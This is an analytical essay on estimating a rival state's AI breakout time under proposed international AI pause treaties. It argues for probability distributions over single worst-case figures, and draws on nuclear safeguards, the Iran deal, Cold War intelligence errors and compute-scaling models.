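# Expressing a Rival's AI Breakout Time as a Probability Distribution

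## Breakout time, detection time and response time

Breakout time, a term from arms control, is the time between a party's decision to break an agreement and its gaining the capability the agreement exists to prevent. Researchers now apply the term to proposed agreements on artificial intelligence, under which rival states, usually the United States and China, would stop or slow the training of more powerful AI systems and check that the other side does the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one such draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and place large groups of AI chips under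 inspection.

A government that signs such a treaty gives up some of its own progress in return for the rival's restraint. Its planners need to know how long they would have to notice and act if the rival started cheating today. Nobody can work this out exactly, so the planners can either settle on one cautious number or give a range with probabilities attached. Their choice affects how much inspection the treaty needs, how quickly governments must be ready to react, and whether the treaty looks workable.

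### The margin

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other side has evidence it will act on. Evidence that leaves everyone arguing does not count. If satellite pictures show an unexplained building and ministers then spend four months debating what it is, those four months belong to detection time. Response time runs from the moment of usable evidence until a countermeasure takes effect, whether that is sanctions, sabotage or the restart of one's own AI programme. Take both away from breakout time and the remainder is the margin:

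margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

If breakout takes 12 months, detection 5 and response 3, the margin is 4 months. If breakout takes only 6 months, the margin is −2 months, so the countermeasure arrives after breakout.

So detection and response together have to take less time than breakout. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state this condition for a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes it as an inequality and models a leading country and a follower that have both paused. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower draws level. Gan also adjusts the plain formula for a pause with only a few months left. The leader will restart on schedule anyway, so its exposure is the shorter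 of the remaining pause and the detection and response time.

Subtracting detection time from breakout time can overstate the margin, because breakout time starts with a decision and detection time starts with a violation, and months of legal preparation can separate the two. A state might decide in January, spend the spring recruiting engineers, and install its first forbidden chips in June. If its breakout takes 12 months from the decision, the other side has only seven months from the first act that anyone could detect. Unless the violation immediately follows the decision, the preparation time also has to be subtracted from the margin.

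### Why AI is harder to time than uranium

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb, and nuclear inspectors use similar reasoning to set their goals for timely detection. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the deal as its model for an AI pause. According to the essay, breakout time is comparatively easy to calculate for nuclear weapons because each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce, and having half the uranium needed for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half.

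There is no agreed endpoint for an AI breakout, so two analysts who agree on every fact about a rival's chips and engineers can still give breakout times a year apart. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, which is partly why they propose low limits. *AI breakout time* sets the endpoint at an AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. Gan sets it at the point where the follower passes the level at which the leader paused, and says that this is an assumption. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes a leader that waits the pause out, but the leader, once it restarts, is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Someone who counts only that last milestone would conclude that the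 breakout failed. For two equally advanced countries, Gan has to choose how large a lead counts as decisive, and tries values from zero to 18 months.

Progress depends on ideas as well as chips. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore expect a model trained at their legal limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. New training methods are harder to inspect than chips because an engineer can remember them. AI systems now supply some of these ideas. *AI breakout time* includes the estimate that going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%, since each model helps researchers build the next. Barnett and Scher write that if AIs that can automate AI research already exist, breakout time may be very short even on limited computing power,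 and states might have to delete those systems, which would be difficult to verify.

Breakout time also depends on when the cheating begins, so each estimate applies to only one start date. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. A follower that cheats on the first day therefore needs 12 months to catch up, while one that waits two years needs only 5.7 months. A treaty that also capped chip production would make breakout time fall more slowly.

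### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, a party stops complying without hiding it and uses all its declared resources for the forbidden work. In a covert breakout, it secretly breaks the limits using hidden resources.

Detection time for an open breakout is close to zero, so nearly everything depends on the response. The time available to respond depends on how much computing power the treaty left in place. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in compliance controls, agreements that rely on verification alone leave the parties with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which a party could redirect at once to the forbidden work, possibly starting an extremely rapid race. A lawful withdrawal would look much the same to the other party. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to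 Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, and a state that withdrew would still own its data centres.

A covert breakout normally uses fewer chips and so takes longer, but detection may take up most of the extra time. Analysts commonly measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with full confidence, even one of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for covert training through its electricity use and aims to discover it within two years. Parshall derives this target from the longest training run worth starting under the slower progress that a treaty would bring. Anything longer would be overtaken by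 a run started later with better chips and methods. The target is generous to the cheater, because discovery on the last day would leave no time for a response.

The two routes require different inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing complies with the rules from making sure that no large undeclared use exists. Undeclared use can take place in a hidden data centre or a known one. A state that secretly runs forbidden training on declared chips combines the two routes, because it has the secrecy of a covert breakout and may have far more computing power to draw on. Checks can be made faster in either case, but the paper gives a rule of thumb that making a verification mechanism ten times as quick costs about ten times as much, as when states file and verify declarations every few days instead of every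 few months.

### The chance of an attempt

Breakout time is how long a rival would need to reach a dangerous capability if it tried. Attempt probability is the chance that it tries in a given period, and this can be low even when breakout time is short. For example, a state could be three months from the capability and have no wish to develop it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives an average of 0.4 successful covert nuclear breakouts per decade. If breakouts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. This percentage reflects how often breakouts happen, and would be the same whether each took six months or six years. It also combines how often states try with how often they succeed, so it is not the probability of an attempt.

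An analyst who trusts the rival may be tempted to lengthen the breakout estimate a little, but this adds a political judgement to a number that others will read as technical. Gan's model shows how much harm that could do. Monitoring just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable has only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A rival that calculates as the model assumes will stay honest, but one that cheats anyway succeeds about 68% of the time. Breakout time and the likelihood of cheating do affect each other, since a shorter breakout time leaves less time to catch a cheat and makes the attempt more tempting. That is a reason to estimate both and report them separately.

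### An illustrative estimate

Suppose analysts have fixed the endpoint, starting date and route, and estimate that the rival's breakout time has a median of 12 months and an 80% interval from 4 to 36 months. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real country.

The median breakout time is 12 months, so breakout is as likely to take less time as more. The 10th percentile is 4 months, which means there is a 10% chance that breakout takes less than 4 months. The 90th percentile is 36 months, which means there is a 10% chance that it takes longer than 36 months. The 80% interval runs from 4 to 36 months, and there is a 20% chance that the true time lies outside it.

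| Chance that breakout takes less time | Illustrative breakout time (months) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 25% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 21 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 95% | 49 |

Plotting these points with months on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, then joining them, gives the cumulative curve. It climbs steeply through the first year and then flattens. A planner can use it to find the time for a given probability, as in the table, or the probability for a given time. At 6 months the illustrative curve is at about 21%, so if detection and response together take exactly 6 months, an attempted breakout has about a one in five chance of finishing sooner.

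The estimate is lopsided, with its lower end 8 months below the median and its upper end 24 months above. This suits breakout time, which cannot be negative but can last for years. A symmetrical bell curve with the same median and 90th percentile would put about 26% of its probability on negative breakout times. The illustrative estimate instead follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Errors are then measured as ratios, so the two ends of the interval, a third of the median and three times the median, are equally far from it. People already reason this way about breakout. *AI breakout time* compares two pauses that planners overestimate by a factor of three, and states a preference for one that they believe gives three years and really gives one over one that they believe gives one year and really gives four months.

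The mean of the illustrative estimate, the average of all possible times weighted by their probability, is about 17 months. It exceeds the median because a small chance of very long breakouts raises it. The true time has about two chances in three of being shorter than the mean, so a planner who treats 17 months as typical is assuming too much time. The 1st percentile of 1.6 months also needs care because it depends on the lognormal shape, and another curve with the same median and 80% interval could give a different figure.

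### An open research question

There is not yet a settled published estimate of this kind for AI. Barnett and Scher list breakout times among roughly 400 open research questions. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip of the H100's class, how long a state would need to build a covert data centre, and how secret algorithms would change the answers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote a detailed scenario for a US–Chinese pause, reported in *Additional research for Plan A* (July 2026) that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. The group estimated the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, in an effort starting a year before a deal. Its 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%, a fourteenfold range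 for a single input.

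## Single worst-case figures and what they assume

A planner given a range as wide as 4 to 36 months may ask only for the low end, usually called the worst case. Analysts use that phrase for at least four different things: a physical minimum, the fastest credible path, a low percentile, and a stack of pessimistic assumptions. For the illustrative estimate, which has a median of 12 months, these definitions can give figures from half a month to four months.

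### Four meanings of "worst case"

The physical minimum is the shortest time the rival's equipment allows. Suppose the forbidden capability needs a training run that would take the rival's chips half a month at full capacity. Breakout then can't take less than half a month. This figure assumes that nothing else adds time, so the engineers have already written the code and connected the chips, and the first attempt works. Better algorithms can lower the minimum by reducing the computation the run needs. The illustrative curve gives about one chance in 10,000 of a breakout in under half a month. If half a month really is the minimum, the true chance is zero, and the curve shows a small chance only because it is lognormal.

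Analysts estimate the fastest credible path by listing the steps of a breakout, giving each the shortest duration they can defend, and overlapping the steps that can run at the same time. If they arrive at 3 months, the illustrative curve gives about a 5% chance that breakout takes less time. A second team, which doubts that the rival would get everything right, might arrive at 5 months, and the chance of a shorter breakout is then about 15%. Both teams would call their estimate the fastest credible path. Since "credible" has no agreed probability, a minister who reads only the two estimates can't tell that the 5-month figure is three times as likely as the 3-month figure to be too long.

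A low percentile gives a short breakout time along with the probability of an even shorter one. In the illustrative estimate, the 10th percentile is 4 months, so there is a 10% chance that breakout would take less time than that. This figure is reliable only if the analysts have the lower end of the curve about right, and that is where they have the least evidence. Choosing the percentile also requires someone to decide how much residual risk is acceptable in an agreement.

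An analyst stacks pessimistic assumptions by splitting breakout time into parts, choosing a cautious value for each and combining them. No single choice looks extreme. In the illustrative estimate, five cautious choices give a breakout time of about one month, as calculated below.

| Meaning of "worst case" | Illustrative figure (months) | Chance on the curve that breakout takes less time |
|---|---|---|
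| Physical minimum | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Stack of five pessimistic assumptions | 1 | 0.2% |
| Fastest credible path | 3 | 5% |
| 10th percentile | 4 | 10% |

All four figures reflect the same beliefs about the same rival. With a planning figure of four months, inspectors and governments together have four months to detect a violation and respond. With one month, the same treaty would need near-continuous inspection and a response agreed in advance, and with half a month it would probably look hopeless.

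### How moderate pessimism adds up

To see where the one-month figure comes from, suppose that training takes up the whole of the breakout and that its length depends on five uncertain quantities:

breakout time = N ÷ (A × C × S × U)

Here N is the number of operations the training would need with today's methods, A is the gain from secret algorithms, C is the number of hidden chips, S is the number of operations each chip can do per month, and U is the share of that capacity the engineers use. Suppose the five are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain. A cautious analyst sets each at its pessimistic 10th percentile, so each has only a one in ten chance of being worse than assumed.

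Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the five errors add together and their total follows a bell curve. If each factor has a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, its 10th percentile lies 1.28s from its median. An analyst who uses the one-in-ten worst value for all five factors therefore moves the total 6.41s below its median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × s, or 2.24s. The stacked figure lies 6.41 ÷ 2.24 = 2.87 standard deviations below the median, and the probability of a result at least that low is about 0.2%, or one chance in 500.

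In the illustrative estimate, each pessimistic choice cuts breakout time to about 61% of its previous value. Five of them together cut it to about 9%, from 12 months to one. To get the 10th percentile of the total, which is 4 months, an analyst would need to set each factor at about its 28th percentile, where each shortens the time by only a fifth.

The 0.2% chance that breakout takes less than a month includes every combination of factors that could produce that result, such as three factors far worse than assumed and two ordinary ones. Multiplying the five one-in-ten chances together gives one in 100,000, which understates the risk because it counts only the cases where every factor turns out at least as bad as assumed.

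Everything so far assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful for a secret AI programme. A government that had hidden more chips than anyone suspected would probably have hired better engineers too, and they would have had longer to work on secret algorithms. The analysts' own errors may also be linked, for example if one informant's reports shaped several inputs. Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones. The table shows the effect of raising the correlation between the logarithms of every pair of factors while keeping each factor's median and spread fixed.

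| Correlation between factors | Chance that breakout takes less than the stacked figure of 1 month | 10th percentile of breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the stacked figure is still more cautious than a 10th percentile, but by a factor of two instead of four. With perfect correlation, the two are equal. Correlation therefore weakens the objection to stacking. It also matters for ranges, because an analyst who treats the factors as independent will publish an interval that is too narrow.

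Correlation can also be negative, usually because the rival has a limited budget. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA estimator, describes an example in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. By 1982, CIA analysts had noticed that the Soviet Union would have needed a massive and very unlikely increase in spending to build all the nuclear forces forecast in the annual National Intelligence Estimates, the American agencies' joint assessments. The forecast for any one missile or bomber might be reasonable, but even the "low" forecasts were too high in total. The analysts couldn't tell which programmes to cut from the forecast, since each was plausible. By 1986 they had a method that ran thousands of random simulations for each variable and would have brought the total down to a more probable level. The director of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining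 the problem in that year's estimate, but it was rejected and the overestimates continued.

The Soviet forecasts added up weapons instead of multiplying factors, and they used no fixed percentile, so the 0.2% figure does not apply to them. They do show that experienced people can approve every line of a forecast whose total almost none of them should believe.

### What the nuclear figures measured

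Nuclear inspectors have worked with single figures for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a bomb. The agency's traditional timeliness goals set how often inspectors must check for a sudden diversion. These goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

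| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds, mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every conversion and manufacturing plant it needs, has tested the processes on substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimates also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. Inspectors assumed these preparations for every state, reasoning that they could not rule them out anywhere.

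The timeliness goals are less strict than the assumptions behind them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. (The IAEA uses "detection time" for the time available to detect a diversion, whereas here it means the time detection actually takes.) Yet each goal is at the slow end of the conversion range or beyond it. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could, on the agency's own assumptions, have finished components about three weeks before the next one. The goals also leave no time for a response. So the agency assumed a highly prepared cheat but inspected at a pace that such a cheat could beat. That may be a sensible compromise between cost and danger, but calling the resulting figure a worst case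 is unclear unless one specifies whether the term refers to the assumption about the cheat or to the inspection schedule.

The IAEA has since partly moved away from using a single premise for all states. It now develops plans for individual states based on six factors, including the state's nuclear industry and the agency's past experience there. A target in these plans can be a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given time. The agency still mainly applies the older criteria to states without such a plan.

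The best-known single figure in arms control is the one-year breakout time behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. American negotiators used that goal to work out limits on Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The calculation assumed an open breakout, in which Iran would abandon the limits and enrich uranium as fast as it could at its known plants. A secret plant would have needed a separate estimate.

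The one-year estimate also covered only the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Making a usable weapon would have taken longer. The negotiators had a good reason to choose the earlier endpoint, since a state can hide a few dozen kilograms of uranium far more easily than a hall of centrifuges, and a response aimed at the enrichment plants would come too late once the uranium had been moved. But people who heard that Iran was "a year from a bomb" could easily mistake the estimate for a forecast of when it would have one. Breakout time under an AI agreement similarly depends on the endpoint, and is shorter if measured to the end of a training run than to the point when the rival has put the model to effective use.

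The usefulness of a one-year breakout time also depended on what governments could do with it, because a breakout figure gives the time available for a response but does not show whether the response will work. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, cites the later American withdrawal from the deal as a reason not to expect arms control agreements, or the political conditions around them, to last. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

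### The case for one cautious number

One argument for using a single worst-case figure has three premises. A rival's intentions may change quickly, so its present good behaviour is no guide. Being surprised would be disastrous. And officials can negotiate and check one number more easily than a curve. Each premise is at least partly true, and we can use the record of Cold War intelligence to test how far each one holds.

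Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, argued that estimates of military capabilities are more useful than estimates of intentions because forces are easier to observe. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, called trying to assess Soviet intentions the biggest trap in the whole process. If they are right, an agreement shouldn't rest on a belief that the rival means well.

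A sudden change in a rival's intentions makes a breakout attempt more likely but doesn't speed up the engineering. It shortens breakout only if the rival had begun preparing earlier, and analysts can include that possibility in the estimate. The chance of such a change therefore doesn't require planners to assume the shortest breakout time.

Estimates of capability can also contain hidden guesses about intentions. In December 1957, after the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, an American estimate projected up to 500 deployed Soviet missiles by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four. Garthoff attributes the error to poor information and to worst-case assumptions that officials considered more prudent than optimistic ones. The estimators didn't know whether Soviet leaders meant to build at full speed, so much of their figure rested on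 a guess about Soviet intentions. The leaders had in fact decided to wait for a better missile.

The main argument for planning around the worst case is the harm that surprise could do. As Garthoff describes Cold War thinking, underestimating the threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. This resembles minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But even then, it was an assumption that overestimating would do no worse. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits a list of fallacies Garthoff published in 1978, notes that options able to deal with the worst case may fail, or do serious harm, against a lesser threat. How the two errors compare for an AI agreement depends on how much harm each would do, and there is no reason to expect the Cold War answer to hold. For example, a treaty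 with inspections strict enough for a one-month breakout might never be signed, leaving both sides with no inspections.

Estimators also face more blame for one kind of error than for the other. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, observes that assessments which turn out just right earn no praise, while there can be "hell to pay" for underestimating a rival's nuclear capabilities. Later assessments then typically compensate. An analyst who expects blame for only one kind of error has a reason to shade the figure away from that error, even if the opposite error would harm the country just as much. When the estimate is a single number, nobody can separate what the analyst believes from what the analyst has added for safety.

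Estimates of timing have swung in the same way. From 1954 to early 1957, American estimates put the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961. After the shocks of 1957, the agencies moved the date to 1958 or 1959. The actual date was 1961, and even then the Soviet Union had fewer than the ten launchers the definition required, so the earlier estimates were right and the later ones were at least two years too early. In 1973, analysts estimated that Soviet missiles would be able to threaten America's land-based missiles by 1982. They then overrated the accuracy of new Soviet missiles, perhaps partly to make up for having underrated it before, and by 1978 they had brought the date forward to 1980 or 1981. By the mid-1980s they had put it off to the early 1990s.

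Exaggerating the threat from intercontinental missiles didn't stop the agencies from underestimating the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. An early 1960 estimate expected 250 launchers, but the Soviet Union ended up with 709. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies underestimated intercontinental missiles as well. Garthoff concludes that the estimates generally overstated the Soviet threat, and that from the early 1960s the errors were mostly in projections of future forces, while counts of existing forces were generally accurate. A breakout time is also a projection, but these cases come from one country's dealings with one rival and can't establish how often worst-case AI estimates would be wrong.

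A single number is easier to negotiate, because diplomats need limits they can write down and inspection teams need a timetable. But the nuclear inspectors and the Iran negotiators verified quantities of material and numbers of machines, not a breakout time. A government can derive such limits from the 10th percentile of a range as easily as from an imagined worst case, and keep the rest of the range for its own planning. The treaty text would look the same, but when new evidence arrived, officials would know how much the 4-month figure had depended on the part of the estimate that changed.

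A worst-case breakout time is hard to check because a slower outcome doesn't refute it. If a rival is caught cheating and turns out to have needed 20 months, that doesn't disprove a worst case of one month, and neither would a dozen such cases. Estimates of the Soviet ability to attack had the same problem. Between 1946 and 1952, they usually put the danger a year and a half to two years ahead, even as the years passed. A date passing without war never proved an estimate wrong, because the estimates never gave the likelihood of war.

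### No natural floor

Another problem with imagining a worst case is that any scenario can be made worse. The rival might have twice as many hidden chips, might have stolen the other side's best model before signing, or might have started two years ago. The only limit is the shortest breakout time that is physically possible, and a treaty that has to survive that will almost always fail.

In 1976 the CIA gave its secret evidence to Team B, a group of outside critics who thought its estimates too complacent. The agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to find submarines without using sound, and by Garthoff's account, Team B regarded that lack of evidence as ominous. Once an analyst reasons like that, no inspection result can lengthen the breakout estimate. Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always overstated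 the danger. Steven Rosen, another commentator on the paper, accepted that Team B got some things wrong but thought the CIA had benefited from facing people who disagreed with it. Garthoff and Rosen disagree partly over whether a frightening scenario serves to challenge an estimate or to replace it.

Domestic politics creates steady pressure to consider further scenarios. Daley argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that each extra measure of assurance in an AI agreement may reveal strategically valuable information, and that limiting this exposure leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. If no one has stated how much doubt is acceptable, there is no obvious point at which these demands should end.

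Adding a new scenario to a range requires giving it a probability. Suppose an official suggests that the rival has stolen a nearly finished model and could break out in half a month, and analysts think there is a 2% chance of this. A planner who uses the worst imaginable case must now plan on half a month, but in the illustrative estimate, adding the scenario at 2% lowers the 10th percentile only from 4 months to about 3.6. People can still argue about whether the weight should be 2% or 10%, and at 10% the 10th percentile would fall to half a month. That is a better argument to have because evidence about the theft bears directly on it.

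Defenders of single figures can use the IAEA's answer, which is to write down a fixed list of pessimistic assumptions and refuse to add to it, setting a floor by convention. This works best where the technology is stable, as bomb-making largely is. A list written for AI in one year might omit the algorithm that matters in the next, and each revision would reopen the whole dispute.

Garthoff's deepest objection is that analysts treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed facts to discover, and rarely considered that American policy, including the response to the supposed threat, might change what the Soviet Union built. Time magazine's *Rethinking The Red Menace* makes the related point that worst-case assumptions about Soviet intentions and about Soviet capabilities reinforced each other. Under an AI agreement, a government convinced that its rival could break out in one month would want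 its own programme ready to restart at once. The rival would see engineers and chips on standby and might prepare in the same way. Both breakout times would then be shorter than before, partly because each side had assumed the other could break out quickly.

### Pessimism as a test of a design

Pessimistic assumptions can still be useful. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues base their study of AI agreements on four of them. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may need to regulate even those uses in detail.

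The purpose is to find inspection methods that would still work if all four assumptions came true. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements even then, and that with a serious effort they could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years. One such scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides had checked. Since the methods work under hard conditions, they should also work under easier ones. The four assumptions are a test of the methods rather than a forecast, so the argument does not depend on how likely they are, and combining them does not weaken it.

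A method that fails under all four assumptions might still succeed in practice. Harack and colleagues' discouraging result for detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons is therefore less secure than their encouraging ones, because the assumptions about secret uses make that problem harder. Pessimistic assumptions can also make a design more expensive than necessary. Someone who set the assumptions about scattered training and fast algorithms to their extremes and reported the result as the rival's breakout time would be treating a stress test as a forecast.

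In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), written with James McKeon, Ankit Panda draws on experience with nuclear weapons to advise AI specialists that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. Panda and McKeon acknowledge that this gets harder for governments as the possible consequences of a technology get worse, which is why the fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. They think fears of a rogue superintelligence and of an adversary crossing a key threshold first play the same role in AI. They also expect the main obstacles to verification to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons, so a technically stronger inspection scheme may not reassure a government that plans around its worst fear.

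The two positions are compatible, because Harack and colleagues use pessimistic assumptions to test a tool, while Panda and McKeon object to using them to guide policy. On the illustrative estimate, an inspection system that can detect a violation and trigger a response within one month would be in time for all but about 0.2% of attempts, and a government that can afford it should want it. A system that needs four months would still be in time for about 90% of attempts, but a planner who had adopted one month as the breakout time would reject it as useless.

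## Estimating how long an open or covert AI breakout would take

Analysts can build a range for breakout time from the same evidence that goes into a worst case. They define the point at which breakout is complete, list the factors that determine how fast the rival could reach it, and give each factor a range of values instead of one pessimistic value. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the resulting breakout time, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts read the percentiles off the results.

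The main inputs are the rival's starting capability, the computing power it can use, the pace of algorithmic progress, what it can copy from other developers, and the delay before research can begin. A simulation combines moderate guesses about these inputs without turning them into an extreme one, and it shows which guess affects the estimate most, though it can't correct poor guesses.

### Fixing the finish line

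To estimate a breakout time, analysts need to define "dangerous AI" as a threshold on a measurable scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale by combining 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. The score of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, a rival whose best model is 0.2 units below the threshold would need a little over four months to reach it.

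Using the 95% interval for the pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, changes this estimate only slightly, to between 3.6 and 5.3 months. Uncertainty about the finish line matters more, because if it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 units away, the estimate ranges from two months to nearly nine.

A single score can also mislead. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A rival that concentrated on automating AI research could be closer to achieving it than its overall score suggests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another incomplete measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science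 problems and write code.

### From a chip count to a number of months

Suppose a leading programme would need W months to get from the rival's starting point to the finish line, and a covert programme has only a fraction r of the leader's computing power. If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent e, the covert programme moves at r^e times the leader's speed, so

breakout time = W × r^(−e)

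The exponent e measures how strongly research speed depends on computing power. A programme with a hundredth of the leader's computing power takes a hundred times as long as the leader if e = 1, and the same time if e = 0. The table gives the multiplier, r^(−e), for values in between.

| Share of the leader's computing power (r) | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 6 |
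| 4% | 2.6 | 5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 4 | 10 | 25 | 36 |

At r = 1%, work that takes the leader one month could take a covert programme 4 to 36 months, even if everyone agrees on the number of hidden chips.

The last column comes from Larsen's *Plan A* (2026), a list of open research questions about the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–Chinese agreement. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a factor of six. Since 10^0.78 is about 6, this implies an exponent of 0.78. Larsen's 80% interval, from 3.5 to 8 times slower, implies exponents from 0.54 to 0.90.

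The exponent is high because a shortage of chips slows progress in two ways. Researchers can run fewer experiments, so they find new algorithms more slowly, and they have to apply those algorithms in smaller training runs. In the model behind Larsen's figure, a tenfold cut immediately slows progress by the full factor of ten. Progress then partly recovers because better algorithms get more out of each remaining operation. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving today. Using the same exponent for a hundredfold cut, as in the bottom row of the table, is a further guess.

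r is a programme's share of the leader's computing power, which is easy to confuse with its share of the world's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, when the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. One percent of the world's computing power was therefore 7% to 10% of OpenAI's. At e = 0.5, the correct multiplier for a programme of that size is between 3 and 4, but an analyst who set r to 1% would get 10. OpenAI's total also includes chips that serve customers. A covert programme has no customers, so its share of the leader's research computing would be higher still.

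### What the formula leaves out

Leaks from other developers shorten a breakout. A covert programme can read published papers, steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). Larsen lists weight theft and distillation among the problems that need more research. Stealing a model could remove most of W overnight. AI Futures Project's full scenario, *AI 2040*, would also make all AI research public, so a covert programme could use every published method.

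A covert programme with smaller training runs than the leader's might gain less from leaked methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. An analyst who assumes that such a programme gets the full benefit of every leaked method will underestimate its breakout time.

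Growth in computing power can shorten or lengthen the estimate. If the covert programme keeps acquiring chips, r rises and the breakout speeds up. But W is usually based on the record of companies that were buying chips every month. A covert programme with a fixed stock of chips can't maintain even its small fraction of their pace, so the formula underestimates its breakout time.

AI systems that do research shorten the later stages of a breakout. A programme with more chips can run more of these systems, so research speed depends more strongly on computing power. Secrecy lengthens a breakout because a hidden team can't recruit openly or order replacement parts from the manufacturer. If the team spreads its chips over several sites to avoid notice, it also has to make chips at different sites work together.

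There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Analysts can include them in the simulation as separate factors with their own ranges.

### How many chips a state could hide

One starting point for r is the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing power. If a leading programme has 10% to 15% of the world total, as OpenAI did, the covert programme has between 0.7% and 14% of the leader's computing power. At e = 0.5, the multiplier is between 3 and 12.

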